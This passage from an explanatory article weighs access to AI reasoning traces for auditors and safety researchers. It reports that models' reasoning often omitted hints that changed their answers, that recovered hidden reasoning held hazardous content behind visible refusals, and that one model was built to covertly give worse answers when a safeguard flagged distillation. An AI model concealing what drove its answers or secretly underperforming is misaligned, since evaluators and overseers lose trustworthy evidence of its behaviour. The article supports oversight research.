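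Customers also can't verify the number of reasoning tokens they are billed for. The length of the recovered text closely matched the reported counts, which suggests that the counts were about right for the models Panfilov and colleagues tested. Outsiders could make that comparison only because of the flaw.

Full access to a model's reasoning trace would not settle how it reached its answer, because the trace can omit what influenced it. Anthropic researchers tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to questions. When the models changed their answers to follow a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. An auditor reading these traces would often have found a plausible but incomplete explanation. Traces are still useful evidence, since one that openly describes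 a bad plan is a good reason to intervene.

OpenAI's 2024 argument for hiding the reasoning also has some merit. If every customer could read the reasoning, the company would be under more pressure to train the model to write reasoning that looks good, which could make it less informative to anyone monitoring the model. But a provider can show the reasoning and still refuse to train on how it looks. Hiding the reasoning also means that only the company selling the model can monitor it.

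Outside safety researchers lose the most. Panfilov and colleagues found that hidden reasoning sometimes contained hazardous information even when the visible answer properly refused a request. They also found passwords that users didn't know they were publishing. Providers were right to fix the flaw, but the fix also removed the method outsiders had used to discover both problems.

Defences that customers can't see also make research harder. Claude Fable 5 was at first designed to give worse answers, without telling the customer, when a safeguard flagged possible distillation. Researchers pointed out that this could corrupt their evaluations, because a test that sends thousands of similar questions can look like distillation. A low score might then reflect the safeguard instead of the model. Anthropic apologised and now visibly sends such requests to Claude Opus 4.8, according to AI Brief's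 *Anthropic reverses Claude Fable's invisible anti-distillation guardrail* (2026). Evaluators can now at least exclude those answers from their results.

Providers could give researchers full reasoning without showing it to every customer. Anthropic already shows full reasoning to some companies under enterprise agreements. A similar contract could let an auditor read traces on Anthropic's own computers, where copying millions of them would be difficult. The provider would still choose the auditors, as in OpenAI's plan to share GPT-4's technical details.
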